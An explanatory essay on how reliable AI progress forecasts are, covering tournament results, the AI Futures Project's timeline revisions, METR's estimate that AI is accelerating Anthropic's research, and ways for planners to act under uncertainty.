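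The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. Expecting more progress in every field would have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse.

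Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so readers can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term warnings to believe.

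The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, described it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile, and not as what the whole team expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable kinds of progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Their dates for the future have moved back and forth:

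| When | What they were forecasting | How the forecast changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By publication in 2025 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress speeds itself up | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI that can do all of a company's coding | A new model gave a date three to five years later than the old model |
| Early 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
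| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gave even odds of its arrival before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the forecasters thought it likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project reported the December change in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the next change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) contained the large revision. Its forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

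The main cause was evidence that AI was already making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had been. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A well-calibrated forecaster meets a surprise of that size about once in 25 forecasts, so it doesn't prove the model was bad. But they think it was wrong somewhere and could not establish where. In December 2025 they had moved their dates later, largely because they had come to expect less of this same speed-up before AI could do all the coding.

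### Research that speeds itself up

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index of test scores behind the twofold estimate was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when METR included every developer's models.

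Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that report, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice as much research. Progress comes partly from training models with more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2.

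Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple formula that Cotra uses, the rate of finding them grows as the square root of the work, so tripling the rate with the same computers takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Applying this to METR's whole range, and supposing that AI caused all of the acceleration, gives:

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of finding better methods | Researchers' work needed |
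| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | about 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The estimates of the overall pace differ by a factor of 2.3, but they imply amounts of work that differ by a factor of nearly ten. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' work by about ten, and Anthropic's staff estimate about twelve.

When progress follows a steady trend, a forecast date tolerates errors in the growth rate fairly well, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this length at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which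 is nearly six years at the slowest of these rates and less than four at the fastest.

When AI does the research, two effects compete. Better AI makes the next improvement quicker to find, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder. Hanson made the second point in 1998. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, but progress in computer chips had not accelerated, because designing each generation was harder than the last. Suppose that the first improvement takes six months, and that the balance between the two effects makes each one take slightly more or less time than the one before:

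| Each improvement takes | Second improvement | Ten improvements | Twenty improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the last | 5.4 months | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| The same time | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 6.6 months | 8 years | 28.6 years |

A forecaster who misjudges the balance by 10% could expect twenty improvements to take ten years when they will actually take 4.4 years or nearly 29. The second improvement would arrive less than three weeks earlier or later than forecast, a difference that a little noise in the test scores would hide. Computing power can't recover the true figure from two data points. Taking more measurements is also becoming difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

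Well-informed people therefore disagree. Cotra reckons a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the recent evidence in several ways and got dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Those methods agree quite well, but several use figures from the same company, so they could share an error. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and remarks that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

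The most serious doubt is about what the test scores measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out that most evaluations use tasks whose results are easy to check. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is an early result, and the team plans to repeat the test with better models. If open-ended research remains a bottleneck, later improvements will come more slowly than the test scores suggest.

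### Forecasts that the companies read

The companies building advanced AI and the governments that might regulate them can read these forecasts, and the forecasters want them to. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and the November update calls for developers to pause or slow down. If a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 persuaded them to do so, it would help prevent the outcome it predicted. The forecast is therefore conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. This condition makes the forecast clearer, but nobody could score it after a large slowdown.

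Competition might make a company react in the opposite way. If its managers read that a rival's research is going twice as fast, they may buy more computers and bring the date forward. Competition can also lead companies to hide data that forecasters need. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outside forecasters therefore have METR's conclusions without many of the reasons for them.

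Anthropic has better data but is not a neutral observer. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its safety policy describes as dramatic. Its managers partly control whether that happens, because they choose how much computing power to use for research.

Forecasts can also affect attempts to slow AI down. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Its author, Scott Alexander, belongs to a movement that is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, and the forecasts did not persuade him to give up. If donors trusted the forecasts more than he did, they might stop giving money, which would make a treaty less likely.

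### Slow institutions

AI could become much more capable without changing society at the same speed. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of the effects. In their example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years.

Suppose a hypothetical drug takes three years to find and nine to test and approve. If AI makes the search twice as fast, the whole process takes 10.5 years instead of 12, and if AI makes it a hundred times as fast, just over 9. A forecaster who has no idea which will happen can still predict the approval date to within 18 months.

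In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further. They call it a scandal that Vinge's "dream of the '90s" still shapes debate about AI, and deny that even AI as capable as people promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, forecasters can keep using what they know about ordinary bureaucracies. But Vinge's idea could still be correct even though it began in science fiction, and the acceleration measured at Anthropic is a better reason to take it seriously than Vinge had.

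Institutions can also change suddenly. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how far computer simulation could replace drug testing, and how to reform the regulators. If a legislature accepted simulated trials, the nine years could suddenly shrink, and forecasting the date would require predicting the legislature's vote. Other uses of AI, such as breaking into computer networks, hardly need an institution's consent. Slow institutions therefore make it easier to forecast the date of a new medicine, but help less with forecasting cybercrime.

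### What planners can use

Governments and firms have to plan even when they can't forecast far ahead. Some of the facts they need for planning don't depend on how intelligent the machines become. The speed of light limits how quickly distant machines can coordinate, and a country that wants to run a large new data centre next month needs a power supply that already exists.

They can also shorten the period that a decision depends on. The 2022 tournament suggests that the current trend is hard to beat as a forecast for the next few years, at least for quantities that change slowly. A ministry that wants a ten-year plan for training programmers could fund two years and decide now which results would make it stop. The flexibility would cost a little more, but the ministry would not need to know what programmers will do in 2036.

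Conditional forecasts help when planners can see whether the condition has been met. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* supposes that a company has an AI that is better than the best human coders in March 2027, and estimates how long it would take to get one that is as good at research. It gives a 15% chance that the same AI could already do both. Otherwise, people working without AI would need about four years, with an 80% chance of taking between 1.5 and 10. The forecast also estimates that the coding AI would make research five times as fast. Dividing by five gives about ten months, with a range from four months to two years, or less if the speed-up grows along the way. The estimate is too vague to use for scheduling, but it suggests that a government might have only months to act after the coding AI appears.

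Planners can also choose policies that do tolerably well in many futures. Take three plans, scored out of 10 according to whether superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027 or much later:

| Plan | Score if they arrive in 2027 | Score if they arrive much later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare only for 2027 | 9 | 1 |
| Prepare only for much later | 1 | 9 |
| Prepare partly for both | 6 | 6 |

The mixed plan has the best expected score as long as the chance of arrival in 2027 is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Mowshowitz puts the chance a little below 50%, and Lifland and colleagues put it above 50%. A planner using these scores doesn't have to decide who is right unless one of the estimates falls outside that range. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion without the numbers, rejecting both plans that need more time and plans with no fallback if events take longer.

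The scores are invented, though, and a real mixed plan might score below 6. Kapoor and colleagues favour making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers is better off whether they fail in 2027 or 2040. But Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so he wants more time. A slowdown would also let forecasters check more of their forecasts against events before anyone had to act on the next ones.
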